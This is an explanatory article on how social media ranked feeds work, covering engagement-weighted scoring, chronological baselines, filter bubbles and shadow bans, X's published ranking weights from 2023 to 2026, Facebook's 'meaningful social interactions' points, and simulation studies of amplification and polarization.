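# Algorithmic amplification, filter bubbles and shadow bans: how social media feeds shape public discourse

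## How a ranked feed works, and what the disputed terms mean

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that a person sees on opening Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (Twitter until July 2023) or a similar platform. Early feeds mostly listed posts from accounts the person had chosen to follow, with the newest at the top. The large platforms now rely on ranked feeds, in which software selects and orders posts for each user. Twitter made the change in 2016. The order matters a great deal because most people never reach the end of their feed. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

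Critics accuse these feeds of bias both against and in favor of conservatives. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into alleged censorship of conservatives, while other reports suggest that right-leaning accounts get more than their share of exposure, as Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*. Both accusations could be true, because a platform might show right-leaning posts more often on average and still quietly hide particular conservative accounts. Evaluating such claims requires some knowledge of how the feeds work and what the disputed terms mean.

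### From a pool of posts to a feed

The platforms build their feeds in much the same way, though the details differ. Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen (the former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents) and Damon McCoy compared Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube in a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They found that all five select candidate posts, rank them and then assemble the feed.

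The platform first selects a shortlist of posts, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), puts the shortlist at a few hundred posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest, called out-of-network posts, come from accounts the user does not follow. The platform may pick an out-of-network post because a friend commented on it or because it resembles things the user has watched.

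For each candidate, a statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching it. The industry calls recorded reactions of this kind engagement. The model bases its estimates on how people with a similar record reacted to similar posts. Age and location help with new users, but past behaviour soon matters much more. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their reactions to more than half a million videos. If conservatives and progressives react to different posts, the data will reflect that difference even if it doesn't include how anyone votes.

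Next the software combines the predictions into one score, usually a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + …

The model learns the probability of each response from data, but people set the weights. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 15 and a share 30. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.2% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of sharing it, which gives a score of 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.26. For an angry remark about a politician, the chances are 10%, 1% and 0.5%, and the score is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.40. The angry remark ranks first, although the user is twice as likely to like the photo. This can happen without any engineer choosing to favour anger, because the weights favour replies and shares. With all three weights at 1, the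 photo would rank first, by 0.203 to 0.115.

Before the feed is displayed, further rules adjust the order of posts. They break up runs of posts from one account, make room for advertisements, and push down posts that another model has flagged, for example as probable hate speech. The software then learns from how the user responds. The *Judicial Primer on Algorithmic Harms* (2026), from STRIPED, a public-health group at Harvard, describes a loop that adjusts continuously to scrolls, pauses and clicks.

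That loop makes it hard to tell whether the user or the ranking is to blame for what a feed shows. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that the user history that trains the ranking was itself shaped by earlier rankings. Even a single click may reflect a post's position rather than the user's interest, since people pay more attention to whatever is near the top.

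Platforms use engagement as a stand-in for what they want, which is users who come back and see advertisements. That outcome is slow and hard to trace to any one post, whereas a like is immediate. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy know of no platform that asks users after each post whether they were glad to see it. The predictions are also much weaker than the reputation of "the algorithm" suggests. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. He thinks the software's power is in the aggregate, where it can find posts that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

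### The chronological baseline

Showing that ranking promotes something requires a feed to compare it with. Researchers mostly use the chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Amplification is how much more a kind of content appears in the ranked feed than in that baseline. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich express it as a ratio, the views a group of accounts gets under ranking divided by the views it would get in chronological order. Morosini and colleagues compare the content's share of each feed and report the relative difference as a percentage. If political posts make up 6% of the ranked feed and 4% of the chronological one, the amplification is 50%. It is also 50% if the shares are 0.3% and 0.2%, so a large figure can describe content that users rarely see.

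A chronological feed has biases even though it uses no predictions. Most obviously, it favors accounts that post often. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much space as one that posts once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulated a chronological feed for Italian Twitter by giving each followed account exposure in strict proportion to how much it posted. In the version of their model fitted to real retweets, visibility also grew with posting, but less than proportionally.

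Real feeds show the same tilt. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. News outlets dominated the chronological feed, probably because they post so often. In Efstratiou and colleagues' reanalysis of these data, six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in the chronological feed were news organizations, including the Associated Press, CNN and Fox News. None of the six made the top ten in the ranked feed. One could say that ranking suppresses the news or that chronological order favours it, and the numbers alone are not enough to decide which description is better.

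A less visible bias comes from the list of followed accounts. People find accounts to follow partly through the platform's recommendations, so past ranking also affects the chronological feed used as a baseline. Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a small simulation of a hundred users whose interests are all drawn from the same distribution. Users see the posts closest to their interests, except that posts from a favoured group get a fixed boost. They have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After fifty rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare the ranked feed with the chronological one.

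When the same boost had applied throughout, the measured amplification was zero, because the favoured accounts had already gained extra followers and the baseline included that advantage. If the past had been fair, a large boost would have shown up as roughly four times the views. When the boost had been strong in the past but was weak at the time of measurement, the favoured group appeared to get less exposure than it should. Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the sizes of these effects mean little for any actual platform. But the direction of the error matters to anyone who reads an audit, and the error can hide a bias toward either political side.

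A gap between the two feeds also does not show that the ranking goes against the user's wishes. A person who follows a newspaper may prefer its angriest stories and have no way to ask for them, so Milli and colleagues asked their participants which tweets they wanted to see. When the ranked feed includes out-of-network posts, the comparison combines the effects of a different order and a different pool of posts.

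The chronological baseline is still useful because many platforms offer it as an option, so comparing against it shows what would change if a user switched. But it is only one alternative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one, since platforms could instead rank posts for long-term value to the user.

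### Words that people use loosely

"Echo chamber" and "filter bubble" cause the most confusion. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views like their own, whatever the cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term and has repeatedly warned of the dangers. A filter bubble forms when personalized selection narrows what a person sees, beyond that person's own choices. The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined that term in his 2011 book of the same name. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* makes the same distinction, and adds that an echo chamber has to cover a person's whole media diet, so someone with a one-sided Twitter feed who watches the BBC in the evening is not in one.

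Many researchers do not keep to the distinction. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, found varying definitions across 129 studies and use "echo chamber" for both ideas. That is defensible in a review of such mixed literature, but the combined term no longer specifies that the software is the cause, which a critic of ranking needs to establish. The rival explanation is selective exposure, people's tendency to choose sources they agree with, which can produce an echo chamber without any ranking.

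Polarization also has more than one meaning. Ideological polarization is disagreement about issues such as taxes or immigration. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Surveys often measure it by having people rate each party from 0 to 100, so a voter who gives her own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50. Either kind can change without the other. For example, a feed full of insults might widen the gap in warmth without changing anyone's view on taxes.

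Demotion means deliberately making a post or an account less visible without removing it. A shadow ban is a demotion that the affected user is not told about. The term comes from early online forums, where a moderator could hide a troublesome member's posts from everyone except that member. People now use it for almost any loss of reach, which is the number of views a post gets or the number of people who see it. But reach varies widely from post to post without any interference, so a week of low reach is weak evidence of a shadow ban.

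### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about feeds tend to slide between these:

- What does the ranking show? Some content may get more exposure than it would in chronological order.
- Does it narrow what each person sees?
- Does it change what people think, or how they feel about the other side?
- Does the platform hide someone without notice?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next, as Twitter in early 2023 shows. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants from the Milli data with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the ranked feed, but participants from the same side had fewer accounts in common there than in the chronological feed, the opposite of what we would expect if ranking sealed people into partisan bubbles. On a measure of partisan sorting that is 0 when party makes no difference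 and 1 when people share accounts only with their own side, the chronological feed scored 0.15 and the ranked feed 0.06.

This may be partly because ranking showed many participants the same few accounts. Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds. The chronological feed reflected whom people had chosen to follow, and partisans tend to follow their own side.

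These figures don't measure changes in opinion. A Democrat who sees more posts from Musk may like him more, dislike him more or scroll past. The figures also cannot show whether Twitter was secretly demoting anyone, since a particular account can lose reach even when accounts on its political side gain reach on average.

### What random assignment adds

Researchers can directly observe what a feed shows. Milli and colleagues recorded both feeds for the same person at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds. A feed's effect on opinions is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same person spending the same month on two different feeds.

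Suppose a survey found that people who use the ranked feed dislike their political opponents more than people who use the chronological one. The feed might be the cause, but people who switch ranking off probably differ from other users in age, interest in politics and many other ways, and any of these differences might explain the gap. A researcher can adjust only for the differences she has measured.

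Random assignment avoids this problem by letting chance decide which feed each participant gets. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the feed, including traits nobody measured. If their attitudes then differ by more than chance would produce, the feed caused the difference. The method also works on accounts. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 sock puppets on X, which are accounts that researchers operate to record what a platform shows. An AI model chose what each one liked and followed. The researchers randomly varied the age, gender or location that an account presented but kept its instructions fixed, so they could trace systematic differences in its feed to the platform's response to the profile.

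Two large experiments that assigned people to feeds reached different results. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election and found no detectable effect on polarization. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned X users to a chronological or ranked feed for seven weeks in 2023 and found that switching from the chronological to the ranked feed moved political opinion in a conservative direction. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments covered different platforms and years, and random assignment supports a causal claim only about the people who took part, on that platform, in those weeks.

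It also provides little evidence about effects that build up slowly or that affect everyone at once. To measure the slow effects, the Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to run "holdout" experiments, which exempt a group of users from design changes for a year or longer. Collective effects are harder to measure because, as Pisani and colleagues observe of the Meta experiment, a study that measures individuals cannot show whether the organization of the debate has changed. A participant who gets a chronological feed, for example, still reads posts by politicians and journalists who write for the ranked one.

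## What published code and company documents show about ranking

Most platforms keep the weights in their scoring formulas secret. X has published more than its competitors, including part of its ranking code in 2023 and its current weights in August 2026. Facebook's formula became public through documents that Haugen leaked in 2021. Such material shows which reactions a company chose to reward and whether it wrote special rules for particular people or subjects. It reveals much less about what appears in anyone's feed, because that also depends on predictions and data that the companies don't publish.

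### X's releases from 2023 to 2026

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk presented the release as radical transparency and as a way to recruit volunteers to improve the algorithm, according to Robison (2023) in *Fortune*.

In that version, each request for a feed gathered about 1,500 tweets, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model reduced that number. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the tweet to predict the user's reactions, as Li and Gao explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5.

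Many accounts of the 2023 code give a larger figure for replies. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, valued a reply at 27 retweets and a reply that the tweet's author answered at 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that Twitter had edited the file once since the release, which may explain the discrepancy. Someone may also have confused likes with retweets, since a reply's weight of 13.5 is 27 times that of a like.

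Readers of the code also found labels that recorded whether a tweet's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Musk himself. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to gather statistics on how changes to the feed affected each group, and the company soon deleted the labels. Such statistics could help a company either avoid political bias or create it, so outsiders could not determine Twitter's intent from the labels alone.

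Musk promised regular updates to the 2023 code, but Social Media Today reports that they never came. X released code for a largely rebuilt system on 20 January 2026. Musk had announced the release ten days earlier and said X would repeat it every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land (2026). The new ranking model, Phoenix, has the same basic design as Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. In its description of the code, X said it had eliminated every "hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers no longer choose which facts about a post the model considers. Phoenix learns what is relevant from what each user has liked, replied to and shared.

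X published the January formula without its weights, which it withheld "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The public therefore knew less about what the new system rewarded than it had known about the old one.

The next major update came on 15 May, almost four months later. In *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the developer nisalrenuja describes it as giving a fuller picture of how the parts fit together, but the weights were still live settings that X could change without publishing anything. In July Musk promised to open X's entire codebase. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) pointed out that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

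The release of 13 August was by far the largest. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that X added the working weights, the filters that hold some posts back, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. TechCrunch, as excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, reported that the codebase grew to 10 or 15 times its previous size. On the same day, X began testing Under the Hood, a tool that lets some users download a summary of the visibility labels on their own posts.

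### The August 2026 formula

X's version of the weighted sum can be written as:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is its weight. Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an AI-assisted reading of the repository. The main weights are these:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
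| Reply | 5 |
| Quote | 5 |
| Sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in other ways | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Antipov gives these figures, as does Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), which reproduces the list from X's configuration file. *Business Insider* reporter Truman Dickerson also read the code, and the numbers Social Media Today took from him match these after rounding.

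Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking post A, a 0.2% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. For post B, the chances are 2%, 1% and 0.005%. These probabilities are invented, and the example ignores all other reactions.

Post A: (0.5 × 0.05) + (5 × 0.002) − (234 × 0.0001) = 0.025 + 0.010 − 0.0234 = 0.0116

Post B: (0.5 × 0.02) + (5 × 0.01) − (234 × 0.00005) = 0.010 + 0.050 − 0.0117 = 0.0483

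Post B scores about four times as high, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it. Almost all of its lead comes from replies. But a post that starts arguments may also annoy people enough to report it. If the chance of a report rose from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 4,800, post B would lose its advantage. The formula therefore rewards provocation only as long as very few viewers report the post.

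X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that the viewer will take that action, such as liking or reporting the post. It does not count the likes and reports the post has already received. Within days of the release, people compared the weights for a report (−234) and a like (0.5) and wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code on 14 August to correct them. X says the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like, so reports would hardly affect the ranking without a very large negative weight. With a 5% chance of a like and a 0.005% chance of a report, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.0117.

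A second obstacle to burying a post with mass reports is that, according to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction in ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. A crowd that arrives through a link in a group chat should therefore have little effect. Even when a reaction counts, it mainly influences what X recommends to people who behave similarly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still do damage through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

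The positive weights are easy to misread in the same way. According to a comment above the list in X's file, each number reflects both how much X values a reaction and how often the reaction happens, as Foreground Digital points out. People rarely copy links, so that prediction needs a large multiplier to affect the score much. A 0.1% chance of a copied link adds 0.02 to the score, as much as a 4% chance of a like. Nobody outside X can separate value from frequency without knowing how common each reaction is. The weights therefore don't show that X considers a copied link forty times as valuable as a like, or that it values reading a news article less than liking a post because opening a link has a weight of only 0.2.

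This makes it difficult to compare weights between years. The weight of a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5 in 2026, and X's former head of product has said that the feed once favoured replies and no longer does, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The weights are consistent with that claim, but X also replaced the model that produces the probabilities. If Phoenix assigns replies higher probabilities than the Heavy Ranker did, a smaller weight could have the same effect. When two people follow each other, X also adds 15 to the weight of a reply to their original posts, bringing it to 20.

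Whether rewarding replies is good for public discourse depends on what people write in them. Li and Gao class replies and quotes as slow, thoughtful responses because they take more effort than likes. They worry that, because the formula adds these signals together, enough likes and reposts can make up for a lack of such responses, and they test the consequences in a simulation. The 404 Media article describes replies as the place where X gets its users to fight. The formula counts a careful correction and an insult the same way, so the weight of 5 is consistent with both descriptions.

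None of the weights X published refers to a party or an ideology. That counts against the simplest accusation, that X wrote a bonus for one side into its scoring formula, at least for the published version. But the same weights could still affect the two sides differently if one side's posts draw more replies or are reported more often by opponents.

### Adjustments after the sum

X also lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author before it builds the feed. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in a batch by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and the fourth by about 0.34. The multiplier for a post with n higher-placed posts by the same author is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, so it never falls below a quarter. The penalty works against frequent posters, whom a chronological feed favours. It applies only within a batch, and Foreground Digital concludes that authors can avoid it by spacing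 out their posts.

X multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75. The same multiplier applies to replies and reposts from followed accounts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, so only original posts from those accounts are exempt. The discount is modest enough that if post B came from a stranger and post A from a friend, B would still rank higher, with a score of 0.0362. We can't infer from the discount what share of the feed comes from strangers, because X can draw on a far larger supply of their posts.

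Another rule helps little-known authors. X can lift one post per feed to around the fifteenth position if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and X has shown the post to fewer than 1,000 people. Another step spreads out similar posts. X also runs separate filters, some of which hide a labelled post only from people who don't follow the author.

One of the filters is openly political. X wrote it to comply with Brazilian electoral law for the country's 2026 elections. It removes certain posts from recommendations but treats posts from followed accounts differently. The programmers quoted the statute in a comment above the code. Published code reveals this kind of intervention well because programmers have to write the intervention as an explicit rule.

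### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

X's weights are too new for anyone to know how politicians and publishers will adapt to them, but Facebook's experience gives some idea. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site but said the time would be more valuable.

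The *Wall Street Journal* published details from the leaked documents in September 2021. They showed that there was also a commercial worry behind the change, because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. It then adjusted the points according to how closely the two people were connected. Before that adjustment, a post with a hundred likes earned 100 points, and a post with ten likes and five significant comments earned 160.

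In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed article about things white people are guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for running it, while the company's pieces on self-care and animals struggled. Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and wrote that their approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

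Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook. In an April 2019 report, two of its researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Other European parties said they worried about the long-term effects on democracy. The documents did not name the parties, so they cannot show whether the change helped the left or the right.

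The people complaining had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own choices, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Parties might have turned more negative in those years anyway. But Facebook's researchers had the company's data and took the complaints seriously. The parties' belief that negative posts would do better also matters, because their posts reach people with chronological feeds too.

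The angry-face emoji provides better evidence that a single weight can change what people see. The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021, also from the leaked documents, that Facebook had given every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like since 2017. Its data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before.

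### What Meta, TikTok and YouTube disclose

The other large platforms have published nothing comparable to X's August release. They explain their ranking in prose, partly because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommendations use. The act also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on a profile of the user.

Meta explains on its transparency site that Facebook's feed mixes posts from followed accounts with out-of-network ones. It also publishes a quarterly report on the most widely seen posts on Facebook. The report shows what actually spread, which code cannot, but the most popular posts are only a small part of what people see, and the list doesn't show why the software chose them. Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system* lists the controls available to users of Threads, the company's text-based competitor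 to X. They can hide a post, which also reduces similar posts, or switch to a chronological feed.

In its 2020 public explanation, TikTok lists the user's interactions, details of the video such as sounds and hashtags, and settings such as language and country as factors in ranking. It says that watching a long video to the end counts for more than living in the same country as its creator, and that an account's number of followers is not a direct factor. YouTube lists clicks, viewing time, shares, likes, dislikes and answers to viewer satisfaction surveys. Neither company gives numerical weights for these factors. A leaked TikTok document that the *New York Times* described in December 2021 contained a simplified formula that multiplied predicted likes, comments and playing time by set values and added up the results, but the values remained secret.

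An outsider can learn from explanations this general that comments matter, but can't work out whether a post that starts a quarrel will rank above one that people enjoy without commenting. X deserves credit for making it possible to work this out.

### What the code leaves out

X says it wants to let people judge for themselves whether its system is fair and whether it limits their reach. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that X hopes outsiders will audit the code and that it will listen to their criticism. X gave some researchers early access to the August code, and Coleman says its engineers will consider improvements that the public submits. Musk has also said that no other social media company does this.

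Researchers criticized the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that X had published a "redacted" algorithm and a "pretense" of transparency, because nobody could use the material for a real audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said X had released the code for running the algorithm but not the model it needs. Both spoke before August, and X has since answered one of the main complaints by publishing the weights. Outsiders can now run parts of the system, and Antipov reports that X also supplied synthetic data and reduced versions of Phoenix for this purpose.

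The published code still lacks the live model's trained parameters, the numbers inside Phoenix that turn a person's history into a probability. The published weights determine how much a predicted chance of a reply counts in the ranking, but the parameters determine whether that chance is 1% or 3%. If Phoenix consistently underestimated how much people enjoy posts from conservatives, or from progressives, those posts would rank lower in the feed, and a reader of the code would find nothing wrong. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, therefore looks for any bias in the trained model rather than in the code around it.

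Thickstun thinks the problem is growing because neural networks, which even the engineers do not fully understand, now make decisions that engineers used to write out as rules. Engadget somewhat exaggerates the contrast. In 2023 the Heavy Ranker was already a neural network that predicted reactions, although Lazzaroni told the site that the old system had scored posts by their actual likes and shares. The newer system goes further because the model also determines which parts of a user's history matter.

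X has also not released the data on real users' behaviour that it used to train Phoenix. Mohsen Foroughifar, who studies business technologies at Carnegie Mellon University, told Engadget that he would most like to see this data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever its design. X has a good reason to withhold it, which is users' privacy. Researchers could train the published model on synthetic data instead, but the results would show how it ranks posts for simulated users and would reveal little about whether the real feed favours one party.

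Users on X don't all get the same version either. According to Antipov, some settings depend on a user's experimental group. The repository also contains features that X has switched off, including an alternative way of scoring posts and a mode that would nearly eliminate strangers' posts from new users' feeds. X could turn these on for some or all users without changing the published code. Foreground Digital advises readers to trust the file over any screenshot of the weights, including its own, because X keeps updating the numbers.

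The code X publishes may not be the code it runs. In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000 after he complained that a tweet by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. Musk denied that his tweets had received more than normal exposure. The code Twitter released six weeks later could not settle the dispute, because a company can add and remove such a multiplier between releases.

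In July 2026 Musk promised to open X's whole codebase and said the company would invite third parties to confirm that the live system matches the public code, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. To confirm this, a reviewer would need access to X's servers, the settings in force and a log of changes to those settings. Regulators can demand some of this, as the European Commission did in January 2025 when it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and preserve records of future changes. Researchers without such powers have to simulate a feed or record what real feeds show.

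## What models and simulations predict

A simulation lets researchers change one rule of a feed and keep everything else the same, which outsiders cannot do on a live platform. But researchers have to specify how the simulated users behave, so the predicted effect of a ranking rule depends on their assumptions about how people click, follow and change their minds.

### How a small leaning can grow

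The basic worry about ranked feeds is a loop in which clicks train the model that chooses what people can click. In an invented example, a user clicks on 6% of the left-wing posts she sees and 4% of the right-wing ones, and the platform divides each new feed between the two sides in proportion to her clicks on the last one. If her first feed has 500 posts from each side, she clicks on 30 left-wing posts and 20 right-wing ones, so 60% of the 1,000 posts in her second feed are left-wing. She clicks on 36 of those and 16 of the right-wing posts, so her third feed is 69% left-wing.

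| Feed | Left-wing share if the whole feed follows her clicks | Left-wing share if half of every feed stays evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 57% |
| 4 | 77% | 58% |
| 5 | 84% | 59% |
| Eventually | 100% | 59% |

If s is the left-wing share of one feed, and a and b are her click rates for the two sides, the left-wing share of the next feed is:

s′ = as / (as + b(1 − s))

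Each round multiplies the ratio of left-wing to right-wing posts by a/b, which is 1.5 here, so the right-wing posts almost disappear even though the user's tastes never change.

The leaning stops growing once her clicks on one feed produce another feed with the same mix. If her click rates are constant and unequal, that happens only when one side's posts have disappeared from the feed. A platform can stop the growth sooner by filling half of every feed with an even mix whatever she clicks, as in the last column. Boredom would also stop it. If her click rate for left-wing posts fell to 4% by the time they filled three-quarters of the feed, their share would stay at 75%. So knowing that a feed has such a loop isn't enough to predict how one-sided it will become, because that depends on how strongly factors like these counteract the loop.

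### Popularity rankings that reward likes and shares

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, modelled a loop of this kind and then ran it with real people. Their model has ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. Readers arrive one at a time. Each clicks on one article and may then like or share it. The software ranks the articles by popularity, and each click adds this much to an article's total:

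1 + ηh

Here h is 1 if the reader also liked or shared the article and 0 otherwise, so η is the bonus for active engagement. Another setting, λ, controls personalization. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers have separate rankings, and a click by someone in one group counts 1 − λ times as much in the other groups' rankings. Everyone therefore sees the same order when λ = 0, and each group's order depends only on its own members when λ = 1.

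To find realistic values for the readers' behaviour, D'Ignazi and colleagues showed randomly ordered lists of articles to 432 Americans in May and June 2025. The articles dealt with gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. People tended to choose articles that matched their own political position, and moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. After clicking, about half of the participants at either political extreme said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

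The model's main result depends on that last difference. With η at 100, a click followed by a like or share counts as much as 101 plain clicks, so people at the extremes have control over the order far out of proportion to their numbers. Readers on the same side with more moderate views then find extreme articles near the top and click on them more often.

In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with every participant's choices. Half of the lists were shared, with neither personalization nor a bonus, and the other half had full personalization and a bonus of 100. On the personalized lists, left- and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of ten on the shared lists and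 3.2 on right-wing participants' personalized lists. Centrist articles moved down from 2.4 on the shared lists to 5.5 on those personalized lists.

This is good evidence that combining personalization with the bonus can change what people read. The experiment can't separate their effects, because every list had both or neither. In the simulations, which varied them independently, personalization separated left-wing and right-wing readers more than the bonus did. The experiment had only three lists for each topic and condition, too few for a significance test that treats a whole list as one observation. "Polarization" here means the distance between the articles that left-wing and right-wing readers click on, and the experiment didn't measure whether participants' opinions changed.

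In the simulations, extremism and polarization both levelled off after 200 to 300 readers. One likely reason is that all ten articles stayed on the list. Each place higher made an article 9% more likely to be clicked, so the top article was only about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one, other things being equal. A real feed chooses from a much larger pool and can drop an article altogether, so it may not have this limit.

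### Quick reactions in an additive score

Li and Gao studied a single step of X's ranking, the weighted sum, and left out the feedback loop. They built a small version of the 2023 ranker and trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election, then kept its predictions fixed and changed only the rule that combines them.

Under the 2023 weights, a tweet that is one percentage point less likely to get a reply can make up for it by being 27 points more likely to get a like. Li and Gao use the term "engagement fungibility" for this trade between quick reactions (likes and reposts) and thoughtful ones (replies and quotes), and argue that it helps unreliable news sources. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33% of replies, reposts and quotes on tweets that linked to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on tweets that linked to mainstream sites.

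Their proposed remedy is a threshold that a tweet has to reach before quick reactions count in full:

gated score = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S is the ordinary sum, S_slow is the part that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and c sets how gradually the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the threshold. Suppose two tweets each have an ordinary score of 1.5, with θ at 1 and c at 0.5. Replies and quotes supply 0.3 of the first tweet's score and 1.2 of the second's. The gate reduces the first score to 0.30 and the second to 0.90.

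In the simulation, a threshold of 1 cut low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 5%, and a threshold of 2 cut it by about 8%. Changing the weights was much less effective. Of 2,083 alternative sets of weights, 74% shifted exposure toward low-credibility tweets, and X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

The direction of the result held in all 46 robustness checks, which included other ways of dividing reactions into quick and thoughtful, another week of data, and a ranker closer in design to X's current one. But the checks provide less independent evidence than 46 separate tests would. Twenty of them combine each of four such divisions with each of five retrainings of the ranker, and other checks test the divisions and retrainings separately. Three more vary the number of simulated users, which can't affect the result because a tweet's simulated spread doesn't depend on it.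 All 46 also use the same kind of ranker score to stand in for what X would really show people.

Overall, low-credibility tweets on the real platform received about a third as many impressions each as mainstream ones. The gate therefore adds to an advantage that mainstream sources already had, although Li and Gao describe it as narrowing a gap.

The gate also doesn't pick out false claims, since those that start arguments get plenty of replies. Li and Gao looked at 851 tweets with Community Notes, which are fact-checks written by X users. The note writers rated nearly all of these tweets as misleading. The tweets relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes, so the gate would demote them slightly less.

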